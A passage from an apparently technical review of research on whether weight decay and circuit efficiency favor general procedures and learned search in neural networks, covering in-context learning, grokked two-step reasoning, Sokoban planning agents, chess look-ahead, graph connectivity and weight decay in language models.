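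In-context learning is the more general procedure, because it also works for labels the network has never seen. To measure it, Singh and colleagues randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two classes within each input. Stored labels don't help here, so only a network that uses the context can do better than 50%. In-context learning is a little closer to search than counting is, since the network compares several items and picks a match. But it is not general-purpose search, because the input supplies the items and the criterion for a match is fixed.

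Without a weight penalty, in-context learning emerged, peaked and then faded over tens of millions of training steps. The training loss kept falling, and the network relied increasingly on stored labels. Training in an earlier study of the same setting stopped after 500,000 steps, too early to show the fading. Making the network deeper did not prevent the fading. This is roughly the reverse of grokking, because a general procedure gave way to memorization.

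Adding an L2 penalty to the loss slowed the fading, and at a suitable strength, in-context learning lasted until the end of the experiment. Singh and colleagues conclude that copying from the context has a lower norm than storing the labels. Circuit efficiency would predict this, because one matching mechanism serves any number of classes, while a table of stored labels grows with each new one. The effect of the number of classes also fits this explanation. With 256,000 images in total, in-context learning was stronger and faded more slowly when the images came from 12,800 classes than when they came from 1,600. However, the researchers did not measure the norms of the two mechanisms separately, so they inferred the explanation from how the networks behaved.

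When the penalty was stronger than 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, and the networks did not learn the stored labels either. In-context learning persisted better when Singh and colleagues penalized only the MLP layers, which process each position separately, or only the layers that encode the images. It still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, which let the network compare positions. They point to earlier evidence that transformers store facts mainly in the MLP layers. A penalty there discourages the network from storing the table, whereas a penalty on attention discourages copying.

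A later mathematical study, *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), derives a case in which weight decay makes in-context learning fade. It models a minimal network with an attention head and an MLP, where one attention weight, w, controls the copying. Without a penalty, w keeps growing, ever more slowly, so in-context learning never fades. With an L2 penalty on w, in-context learning can fade once the network has memorized enough of the training data.

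For example, suppose the data loss pushes w up with a force of 0.01, and the penalty pulls it down with a force of 0.001 × w. The two balance at w = 10. If memorization then lowers the loss so far that the upward force drops to 0.0001, they balance at w = 0.1, and the network has practically stopped copying. The penalty coefficient hasn't changed, but the data loss now pushes too weakly to maintain the copying mechanism. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* concludes that whether the general procedure survives depends on how far the network can memorize and how strongly the penalty acts on each part of the network.

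In both studies, a penalty on attention alone doesn't preserve in-context learning. Without any penalty, in-context learning faded in the transformers but doesn't fade in the minimal model. Singh and colleagues offer two guesses about why it faded. The first is that copying may never become quite as precise as a stored label, because attention always spreads some of its weight over the wrong items, while cross-entropy loss keeps rewarding more confident answers. The second is that copying and storing labels may compete for room in the vectors that carry information between layers. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, which supports the second guess. Singh and colleagues left the first for future work.

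The transformer experiments are the clearest evidence outside modular arithmetic that a norm penalty can determine whether a network learns a table or a general procedure. In modular addition, networks could often reach the formula without weight decay once other obstacles were removed. Here, training without a penalty moved toward the table, and adding the penalty led to the general procedure instead. The experiments used small transformers with two random seeds per setting. Adam minimized a loss that included the penalty, which differs from AdamW's decoupled weight decay, so the useful range of strengths may not carry over to AdamW.

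### Combining two stored facts

Larger networks also have to combine facts they have learned separately, which counting and copying labels do not require. From "Ada's boss is Ben" and "Ben lives in Oslo", a network should be able to infer that Ada's boss lives in Oslo. Ben is the bridge between the two facts, and a network that answers in a single pass has to identify him internally.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained eight-layer transformers on an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts. The training data contained all of these facts but only some of the two-step combinations. In one run, the training data had 7.2 combinations for each single fact used to build them. The network fitted this data within about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations was then at most 9.2%. After about 50 times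 as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly.

This delay was shorter with more weight decay and longer with less. Wang and colleagues explain this through circuit efficiency, using the number of facts a network has to store as a stand-in for its norm. A memorizing network in that run stores the 40,000 single facts and 273,600 combinations. They traced how changes to internal activations affected the answers and found that the generalizing network's lower layers look up the bridge and its upper layers look up a fact about the bridge. The upper layers need their own copy of each fact that can come second, so this network stores at most 78,000 facts.

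| Combinations per fact | Stored by the memorizing network | Stored by the two-stage network |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 176,800 | up to 78,000 |
| 7.2 | 313,600 | up to 78,000 |
| 9.0 | 382,000 | up to 78,000 |
| 18.0 | 724,000 | up to 78,000 |

As the explanation predicts, networks generalized sooner when the ratio was higher. At a ratio of 18, a network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not change the relative speed. Wang and colleagues argue that this corrects the idea of a critical dataset size, and that the distribution of the data decides the outcome. The two findings are compatible because the formula for modular addition has the same norm however many sums the training set contains, while in this task the general procedure also has to store every fact. Doubling the entities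 doubles what both networks store, so their relative efficiency stays the same.

The generalization was incomplete. Wang and colleagues had kept 5% of the single facts out of every training combination. The networks learned these 2,000 facts but never combined them, even after two million steps. They stored the facts only in the lower layers, because no training example had required them in the upper ones. Weight decay can't fix this and probably makes it harder to fix. A second copy of the facts would increase the norm of the weights without lowering the training loss, so a penalty on the norm favors leaving it out. On this task, then, weight decay sped up the learning of a procedure that covered only the kinds of combination that appeared in training.

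### One set of weights for both steps

If the lower and upper layers had the same weights, one copy of each fact would serve both steps. The network would need to store only 40,000 facts, and the held-out ones would be available for either step, so the more general solution would also store fewer facts. Wang and colleagues tested this by making the first four layers share their weights with the last four. The network learned to combine the held-out facts, though much more slowly than the others.

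*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy et al., 2026) confirmed the effect in the same kind of invented world, using networks that apply the same four layers one, two, four or eight times. The network that applied them once, an ordinary four-layer transformer, never combined the held-out facts. With two applications, the network learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers applied twice, but it failed however long it trained, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

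The looped networks learned in three stages. They first fitted the training set, much later solved new combinations of familiar kinds, and combined the held-out facts only after nearly perfecting the familiar kinds. Kohli and colleagues examined the networks with the logit lens, which decodes intermediate activations as if they were the final output. In the first stage the networks answered correctly without a recognizable bridge, which suggests memorization. The bridge appeared in the second stage. The ordinary transformers could also find the bridge for held-out facts, but then failed to take the second step.

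With more repetitions at run time, the looped networks could also follow longer chains of facts than they had trained on. Training with a varying number of repetitions worked best. But too many repetitions made the predictions worse, which limited how long a chain the networks could follow. Kohli and colleagues also cite a larger experiment by Saunshi and others, who trained looped and ordinary transformers on 250 billion tokens of text. The looped ones did relatively better at reasoning but were worse at recalling facts and predicting text. Sharing weights thus seems to hurt performance on data where memorization helps.

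In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on the same kind of two-step task, using the architecture of the Tiny Recursive Model, a small puzzle-solving network from 2025. When the training data included a few combinations with each held-out fact in both positions, the network reached the general solution in about 300,000 steps, compared with roughly a million without them. The logit lens showed the same route through the bridge in both cases. The researchers therefore doubt that grokking is the sudden arrival of a new way of reasoning. They think the route forms early and long training gradually connects more of the stored facts to it.

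They also produced what they call fake grokking. When the extra training combinations contained the held-out facts only in the second position, test accuracy rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the right bridge no longer showed up in the middle layers under the logit lens. So a late jump in accuracy, with or without weight decay, is not enough to show that a network has learned the intended procedure.

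The researchers taught the real two-step networks 2,000 new facts and tested combinations that included them. The networks could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but when a new fact had to come second, they found the bridge but failed to complete the second step. To complete it, they needed either another long period of training or many more examples. A procedure that worked on any fact would need neither, so even with shared weights these networks had not fully separated the rule from the facts they learned it on.

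### A search that happened during training

Some tasks that use two facts don't need two steps in sequence. Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers to compare attributes, such as the ages of two people. The networks succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a training comparison, because the lower layers could look up both ages at the same time. They therefore needed only one copy of each fact and no loop.

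They then made the comparison much harder. For some people, the training data gave ages only indirectly, through comparisons with people whose ages it gave directly. To work out whether Ann is younger than Eve, one might have to find somebody older than Ann and somebody younger than Eve, and check from their known ages that the first is no older than the second. For each person in a question there were more than 50 comparisons to look through, and nothing in the wording showed which ones mattered, so the task seems to call for a search.

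A transformer trained far beyond the point of fitting its data got 99.3% of these questions right. Wang and colleagues found the same circuit in it as in the simple comparison task. During training, the network had gradually inferred and stored most of the hidden ages, although none were given in the training examples. It could then answer a question by looking up two ages and comparing them, without searching for connecting people.

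This result partly fits the compression argument, since storing an age takes far less space than storing 50 comparisons. But the compression removed the need for search at run time instead of producing a search procedure. The network combined the comparisons during training and stored the results as a table. Weight decay was part of the standard training setup, but Wang and colleagues varied its strength only on the two-step task, so it isn't clear how much it contributed here. The example does show that a network can solve a problem that looks like search by using compact storage and a fixed comparison.

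## Have trained networks been found to search, and did a norm penalty cause it?

The transformer that stored people's ages could avoid searching because the same people kept coming up. A network can't look up a stored answer to a puzzle whose layout is new each time, and the answer may depend on a long chain of moves. Researchers have therefore looked for search mainly in networks that play games and solve puzzles. Good play alone is weak evidence of search, because a network can also play well by using a large set of rules. In the stronger studies, researchers read a planned move from the network's activations, change it, and check whether the network's behavior changes to match.

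### Reading and editing a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a type of network that plays Sokoban well. The version that later researchers studied most has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before every move. Each layer's memory is a grid that matches the puzzle, with 32 numbers per square, and it carries over from one move to the next. The recurrent layers reuse the same weights on every pass and at every square. The network learns by trial and error from rewards, without a programmed search or a model of the game.

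Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a network on 900,000 levels, after which it solved 97.3% of new ones. They examined it with probes, small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe used the 32 numbers for a single square to predict whether the agent would push a box off that square again and in which direction. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. At the second layer, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe given only the puzzle square itself scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

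A forecast could be present in the activations without affecting the agent's behavior, so Bush and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 more in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6%. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

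Another 200 levels tested foresight. A box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto the target right away blocks the way to a second box. The agent solved none of these levels when it could act immediately, but it solved the vast majority when the researchers first made it stand still for a few steps, which gives it extra passes through its layers. Writing the missing part of the plan into its activations also let it solve levels that it otherwise failed.

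In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) separately trained the same architecture and measured how far ahead the plan reaches. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Edits worked less reliably on hard standard levels than on handmade ones. Attempts to redirect a box succeeded in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success in any one of the three other directions counted.

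Taufeeque and colleagues also examined why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward. Forcing it to stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles, and its plan improved faster during circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. They conclude that training rewarded circling because it gives the network time to extend its plan. In effect, the network learned to run its loop for longer on hard levels.

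### From a plan to a search

Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" narrowly, to mean comparing competing plans, which may be partial. A network can therefore have a plan without searching. In 2024 they reported, with low confidence, that their network did not search. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the thinking time a level needed did not track the number of positions the A* algorithm had to examine.

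A year later, largely the same group published a different account of the same network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, sorted its 96 channels (32 in each of three layers) by what they respond to. They found 59 that hold parts of the plan. One, for example, is active on squares from which a box will move down. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41.3%.

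Because the plan sits in individual channels, the researchers could read much of the algorithm from the weights. Some weights detect boxes and targets and activate the path channels beside them. Others copy each activation to the next square in the same direction, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and a weaker set turns corners. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation, which the same copying weights carry back along the path. This erases the last part of a blocked route so that an alternative can form. Where two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. In a level with two equally good routes, the one with slightly stronger activation soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the weights that connect the two directions.

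This is a search in the narrow sense, since the network builds several partial routes, discards those that fail and keeps one. But its evaluation is crude. The network does not compute a route's length, and shorter routes tend to win only because their two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The weights also favor going straight over turning, and certain directions when routes are tied. These biases are heuristics inside the search, much as Wentworth expected.

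Taufeeque and colleagues say the network settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They point out that training slightly penalized every step, but the activations that decide between routes do not record length, so the learned objective differs harmlessly from the trained one. Their claim is reasonable if "objective" is read loosely. But the network receives only one part of the goal as input, the positions of the targets. The weights fix how boxes move and that they belong on targets, so a different kind of goal would require different weights. The network has learned to search for routes in Sokoban, which is much narrower than general-purpose search.

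The procedure does generalize within Sokoban. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, but in 2024, with a new output stage attached, it solved long zigzag levels up to 15 by 15. It failed on larger ones, however much computing time it had. The 2025 paper reports that multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 kept longer paths stable and let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level. A table of stored solutions would have no path-extending weights to scale up.

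### Planning without a loop

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a residual network, which has no loop, on the same levels. A probe on its activations predicted the future directions of boxes with an F1 score of 0.845, close to the 0.864 for the looped network. The plan formed over the early and middle layers, and the network rebuilt it from scratch at every move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network.

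A network therefore does not need a loop to make a long plan. But the looped network, with 1.29 million parameters, solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels after two billion training steps, while the residual network, with 3.07 million, solved 59.4%. On the easier standard test they were nearly equal, at 99.3% and 97.9%. Repeating the same layers probably helped, but the two networks differ in other ways, including the memory that the looped one keeps between moves.

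### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves, without the tree search. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and its input has one position for each of the 64 squares. It chooses a move in a single pass and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

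In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate. To test whether the network uses the rook move when it chooses the knight move, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the combination fails. They ran the network on both boards, then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board's run into the original board's run. If the network then rated the knight move much lower, the copied activations had replaced information it needed.

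The square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. (A move here is one player's turn, so the same player makes the first and third moves.) Replacing that landing square's activations in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's landing square and the altered square, replacing the activations of the most sensitive other square was equivalent to lowering that probability from 50% to 37%.

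Jenner and colleagues traced how the information travels. One attention head often carries it from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the right move's probability by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%, or more. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's landing square, the drop was at least as large in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe recovered the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

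These figures come from positions that Jenner and colleagues chose to make look-ahead likely. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83% of those, the second move lands on the same square as the first, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. They followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, so they claim look-ahead but not search.

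Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also gives evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, though this varies greatly with the position. That brings Leela closer to search in the narrow sense, but heuristics still matter. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether look-ahead fails in them or works and is then overruled. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead.

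Leela's training can also explain why it looks ahead, without any preference for simple solutions. The network learned to predict the results of tree searches that an earlier version had run, so a network that reproduces part of that search will match its training labels better.

### Paths through graphs

Researchers can control what a network needs to compute more easily with graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) joined by links, than with board games. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that a small transformer can learn to find connections in a graph if it trains on the right mixture of examples. The researchers extracted the computation from the trained model and found that, for every vertex at once, the model keeps a set of vertices reachable from it and enlarges that set at each layer.

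The number of vertices a model can search grows exponentially with its number of layers, because the distance each set covers can double with each layer. Suppose five vertices form a chain, A to E. After one layer, each set contains the next vertex, so A's set contains B. In the second layer, A can add everything in B's set, which gives it C. In the third, it can add everything in C's set, which by then contains D and E. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves an even faster rate for a simplified transformer. With L layers, it can handle graphs in which any two connected vertices are at most 3ᴸ links apart, which is 27 links for three layers.

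Parallel search weakens the argument that unrolled search has a large norm because every step adds to it. In the maze example, each of the 50 steps added 200 units to the squared norm. If each layer instead tripled the distance covered, four layers would be enough. At 200 units per layer, they would add 800 units, and the number of training mazes above which weight decay favors search over rules plus stored exceptions would fall from 99,000 to 7,000. Each layer would probably need more than 200 units, because it must keep a set for every cell, not only for the entrance. Even so, when an algorithm has a parallel version, its number of sequential steps is a poor predictor of its norm in a transformer.

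Whether this procedure counts as search is less clear. The model is given the destination and explores the graph, but it only determines whether a route exists and doesn't rank routes. Ye and colleagues describe their version as equivalent to taking powers of a matrix that records which vertices are linked, which sounds more like applying a formula than searching.

The procedure is also fragile. According to *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, larger graphs are harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor letting the model write out its search step by step solves the problem. Ye and colleagues trace failure to the training data. A model learns the exact algorithm when most training graphs are small enough for its layers, but graphs beyond its capacity push it toward a heuristic based on the number of links each vertex has. Restricting the training data to graphs within the model's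 capacity led both simplified and standard transformers to the exact algorithm. Of these studies, this one comes closest to isolating a cause.

A transformer can succeed on such a task without searching. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grid-shaped graphs, but poor generalization on graphs made of separate chains. The paper proposes that a grid fits into a space with few dimensions, where the network can more easily tell whether a path exists. For example, if all the links in a grid run right or down, the network would only need to compare the two nodes' coordinates. As with the looped maze network, accuracy alone would not distinguish this method from search.

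Jenner and colleagues also mention that Brinkmann and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths in trees and identified an interpretable reasoning algorithm in it. Jenner and colleagues note that both the network and the task are much simpler than Leela and chess.

### Arithmetic from many rules

The language models that Nikankin and colleagues examined are at the other extreme and do arithmetic with a collection of simple rules. One neuron raises the scores of answers such as "5", "05" and "005". The researchers classify it under two heuristics, one for answers that match a digit pattern and one for answers between 4 and 6.

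Together, rules like these can produce an exact answer even though none of them computes the sum. For 47 + 38, one neuron might favor answers in the eighties based on the rough size of the two numbers, and another might favor answers that end in 5 because the numbers end in 7 and 8. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, but only 85 gets a boost from both. The model does not propose an answer and check it, and no part of the procedure could be given a different goal. If one rule misfires, the model makes an error that an exact algorithm would avoid.

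Arithmetic is a small part of what a language model does, so this doesn't show that these models never search. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, notes a substantial gap between explaining a behavior in GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model, and explaining planning in the largest current systems.

### Which weights the penalties touched

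The table compares the cases by architecture, regularization, the scope of any search and the role of heuristics. "Not established" means the evidence above does not link the result to any particular penalty.

| Network | Looped? | Norm penalty | Scope of search | Role of heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, DRC | Yes | L2 on move scores and output layers only | Finds routes for boxes, tied to Sokoban | Biases toward straight lines and certain directions; 21 of 96 channels unexplained |
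| Sokoban, residual network | No | Same as for the DRC | Holds a long plan; whether it compares plans is unclear | Not measured |
| Chess, Leela | No | Not established | Looks ahead in sharp positions, probably along several lines; tied to chess | Large, and can override look-ahead |
| Graph transformers | No | Not established | Finds what is reachable from every vertex, tied to graphs | Link counting takes over when training graphs are too large |
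| Arithmetic in language models | No | Not established | None found | Explain most of the accuracy |

None of the findings about chess or Sokoban comes from comparing networks trained with and without a weight penalty. Researchers studied what the networks had learned and mostly took the training settings as given. The Sokoban papers do describe the penalties used in training.

Bush and colleagues added two L2 penalties to the loss, one on the action scores with a coefficient of 0.001, and one on the weights of the output layers for move choice and estimated future reward, with a coefficient of 0.00001. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues used the same penalties but divided both coefficients by 640, because they averaged the loss over steps instead of summing it. At that strength, a weight of 1 in an output layer adds about 0.00000002 to the loss. They believed that the regularization had "essentially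 no effect" and kept it only to stay close to the 2019 setup.

Neither penalty acts directly on the recurrent weights, which the network uses to extend, prune and select routes. The penalty on action scores can influence those weights indirectly, but it discourages extreme scores, not large weights. The best-documented case of learned search therefore arose with almost no norm penalty, so a norm penalty is very unlikely to have caused it, and search can evidently emerge without one.

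Explanations other than weight decay fit the Sokoban results better. The training set had 900,000 levels, each needing its own sequence of moves, and Hubinger and colleagues expect a model to gain from working out its answer at run time in that situation. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, so a short list of rules is unlikely to solve every level. The network's design helps as well, because it reuses weights at every square and on every pass, which lets one rule extend paths of any length.

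These studies leave open what a real weight penalty would do. It might remove stored rules that the search doesn't need, or it might weaken the path-extending weights, which have to be large enough to keep long paths stable. The agent needed those weights to be 1.4 times larger to solve a 40-by-40 level, which suggests that weakening them is a real risk. More training might also shift the balance between search and heuristics without any penalty. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found that extra thinking time helped less on medium levels after about 200 million training steps, and they speculated that the network had developed better heuristics for when to think.

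An experiment with existing tools could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train the looped and the residual Sokoban networks with several strengths of weight decay, including zero, applied to all the weights, and use several random seeds for each. They would measure how far ahead the plan reaches, how much the solve rate falls when they erase the plan, and whether competing routes still suppress one another. If search requires a large weight norm when a network has to store separate copies of a step, increasing the decay should damage planning in the residual network sooner than in the looped one. If weight decay favors search in general, planning should become stronger in both, at least until the penalty is so large that the networks can no longer fit the task.

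## Does the argument carry over to large language models?

Unlike the Sokoban networks, language models train with a real weight penalty. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that a decay constant of 0.1 under AdamW has become a common default. But the toy experiments in which weight decay replaced memorized answers with a general procedure had three features that language-model training may lack. The size of the weights substantially affected which function had the lowest total loss, training continued long after the network had fitted its data, and the competing circuits fitted the data equally well.

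### Weights that feed a normalization layer

Modern language models contain normalization layers, which rescale a vector of activations to a standard size. Suppose a weight matrix W multiplies an input x, and a normalization layer follows. For any positive number c,

Norm(cWx) = cWx / ‖cWx‖ = Wx / ‖Wx‖ = Norm(Wx),

and therefore L(cW) = L(W).

In a scale-invariant block, shrinking the weights W to a hundredth of their size changes neither the output nor the data loss. The block can therefore compute any of its functions with an arbitrarily small norm, so a lookup table and a compact procedure no longer differ in the norm they require. Li (2026), in *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, reaches the same conclusion by following the weights during training. Because the size of W does not affect the data loss, the gradient of that loss changes only the direction of W.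 Weight decay changes only its size, so it never directly pushes W toward a different function.

Weight decay does have an indirect effect. It keeps the weight norm down, which raises the effective learning rate, the ratio of learning rate to weight norm. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so each step has a roughly fixed length. A step of length 0.1 turns a matrix of norm 100 by about 0.001 radians, and twice as far if weight decay has halved the norm.

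In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether changes in the effective learning rate explain the effect of weight decay on language models. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on web text and found that decay constants of 0.1 and 0.3 gave a lower final training loss than no decay. They then trained without decay but adjusted the learning rate at every step to reproduce the effective learning rate of the runs with decay. The loss curves matched from start to finish. This required 32-bit precision, because runs without decay diverged in a common 16-bit format. They concluded that weight decay is not useful as an explicit regularizer, though they acknowledged that they had not run truly large experiments.

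Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the test on models of up to a billion parameters, with several architectures, datasets and optimizers. In 26 comparisons between runs with different weight norms but the same effective learning rate, the median difference in loss was 0.0025. Changing only the random seed in one representative setup changed the loss by more than 0.01.

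The calculation above can't fully explain these matches, because real transformers are only partly insensitive to the size of their weights. Each layer adds its output to a running total before the next normalization, so doubling one layer's weights changes its share of the total. Many normalization layers also multiply their output by a learned list of numbers called a scale vector. When Liu and colleagues held these vectors constant, which should make the calculation more accurate, the loss curves matched less well, and the researchers don't know why. According to *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026), weight decay on some scale vectors restricts the functions a model can express, so weight decay still directly affects a very small part of the network.

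### Equal losses and different insides

Matching loss curves are strong evidence that models train at the same speed, but much weaker evidence that they learn the same circuits. Dead-end filling and path search would have the same loss on loop-free mazes, and a loss averaged over billions of tokens could easily hide a difference in how models handle a few of them.

Weight decay changes the internal structure of a language model, at least when it is strong. Han and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different decay constants. In a 1-billion-parameter model, a constant of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss, which suggests less memorization. D'Angelo and colleagues had found that gap close to zero even without decay, but in a much smaller model.

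But the default weight decay constant of 0.1 left the attention matrices close to full rank. When the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter, the default also gave a lower validation loss than 0.3 or 1.0. A developer who chooses the constant by validation loss may settle on a value too small to simplify attention much. Han and colleagues did not match effective learning rates between their runs, so their results don't show whether the lower rank came from the penalty or from the weights changing direction faster.

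A higher effective learning rate can also favor some functions over others. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers that ended with the same weight norm and training loss but different test errors, depending on the learning rate earlier in training. They conjecture that weight decay keeps the loss from falling to zero, so the noise in gradient descent persists and steers the network toward functions that are less sensitive to changes in the parameters. Such sensitivity is closer than the squared norm to the measure in Jacot's theorem, which counts weights by how strongly the output responds to them. The conjecture concerns image models that see the same pictures hundreds of times, so it may not apply to language models.

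Li also tested a penalty that normalization doesn't cancel. A matrix acts with different strengths along different directions, and these strengths are its singular values. Suppose they are 10 and 1. Weight decay of 10% leaves 9 and 0.9, which is the same matrix on a smaller scale. Li's penalty, which is closely related to the nuclear norm, subtracts the same amount from each. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 9.1 and 0.1, which almost removes the second direction. Li applied it to a two-layer transformer with normalized attention learning addition modulo 97. Trained on 40% of the pairs, the network passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, while the same network with ordinary weight decay stayed below 50%. Ordinary decay did work with more data and a larger constant. The paper is a preliminary draft, and Li doesn't claim to have shown that the lower rank caused the generalization.

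### One pass through the data

In the two-phase picture of grokking, a network fits its data and then drifts toward smaller norms over a time of order 1/λ. D'Angelo and colleagues trained their GPT-2 for 50,000 steps with a learning rate that fell from 0.0006 to 0.00006. With a decay constant λ of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would have lost about 80% of its size by the end. Decay therefore had enough time to remove unused weights, but the run was far too short for the long delays seen in grokking experiments.

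Language models also rarely keep training on a dataset they have already fitted, because they typically read their training text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless reported a form of grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten saved versions from its training and counted a passage as memorized once its loss had fallen to a low level and stayed there. They then paired groups of these passages with similar benchmark questions. In each pair, benchmark accuracy rose after the loss on the passages had leveled off, and the delay was longer for passages the model learned later. Over the same period, the model came to process different passages in more similar ways.

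These results suggest that a model's internal organization can keep changing after its loss on some data stops falling. But Li and colleagues grouped benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently right, so a late rise in accuracy within each group partly results from the method. They also acknowledge that the loss on a passage can level off before the model has trained on it, which is closer to generalization than to memorization. They did not vary weight decay, so their study doesn't show whether it caused the reorganization.

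### Circuits that fit only part of the data

Circuit efficiency compares the norms of two circuits that produce the same logits on the same training data. Varma and colleagues warn that the concept is less well defined for realistic models, where many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, each contribute part of the answer and none reaches perfect training accuracy. Han and colleagues report a best validation loss of 2.61 for their 1-billion-parameter model with 140 tokens per parameter, about the loss of a model that always gives the right token a 7% probability.

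When circuits fit different parts of the data, weight decay favors those that lower the average loss most relative to their norm penalty. Suppose a search circuit lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a million, and a simple rule lowers it by 0.1 on one token in a hundred. The rule lowers the average loss 500 times as much, so it can justify a norm penalty 500 times as large. Training on ordinary text with weight decay therefore favors circuits that are useful often. Search might be useful mainly on rare, difficult passages, and handling those badly raises the average loss very little.

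Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking also requires two well-separated groups of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, with nothing in between. Heuristics fall between the two, and language models have plenty of them, as the arithmetic neurons show. The comment on *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* that grokking setups differ materially from language-model training therefore seems right. Varma and colleagues still expect efficiency and learning speed to matter in large models, but they don't expect a sharp switch from one solution to another.

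### Too much text to memorize

Language models would face strong pressure toward compact solutions even without weight decay. Hubinger and colleagues listed limited capacity as one source of simplicity, and Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured that capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained GPT-style transformers on increasing amounts of random strings, which a network can only memorize, and found that the networks could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, the networks memorized until they were roughly full. As the dataset grew beyond that point, they stored less about individual passages and learned more reusable patterns.

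Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.002 bits per token. It can't store more than a tiny fraction of the text word for word, whatever its weight norm. This limit applies to the number of bits a solution takes up, so it is closer to a limit on description length than a penalty on the squared norm is. It doesn't specifically favor search, though, because a good set of heuristics also compresses text, and in an unrolled network every extra copy of a search step uses some of the capacity.

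Capacity is not the only factor in small models, however. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers on modular division and found that some networks with ample room to memorize the training pairs generalized immediately. They explain this as a race between memorizing and generalizing. In their experiments, the number of passes through the data needed to memorize random labels was roughly

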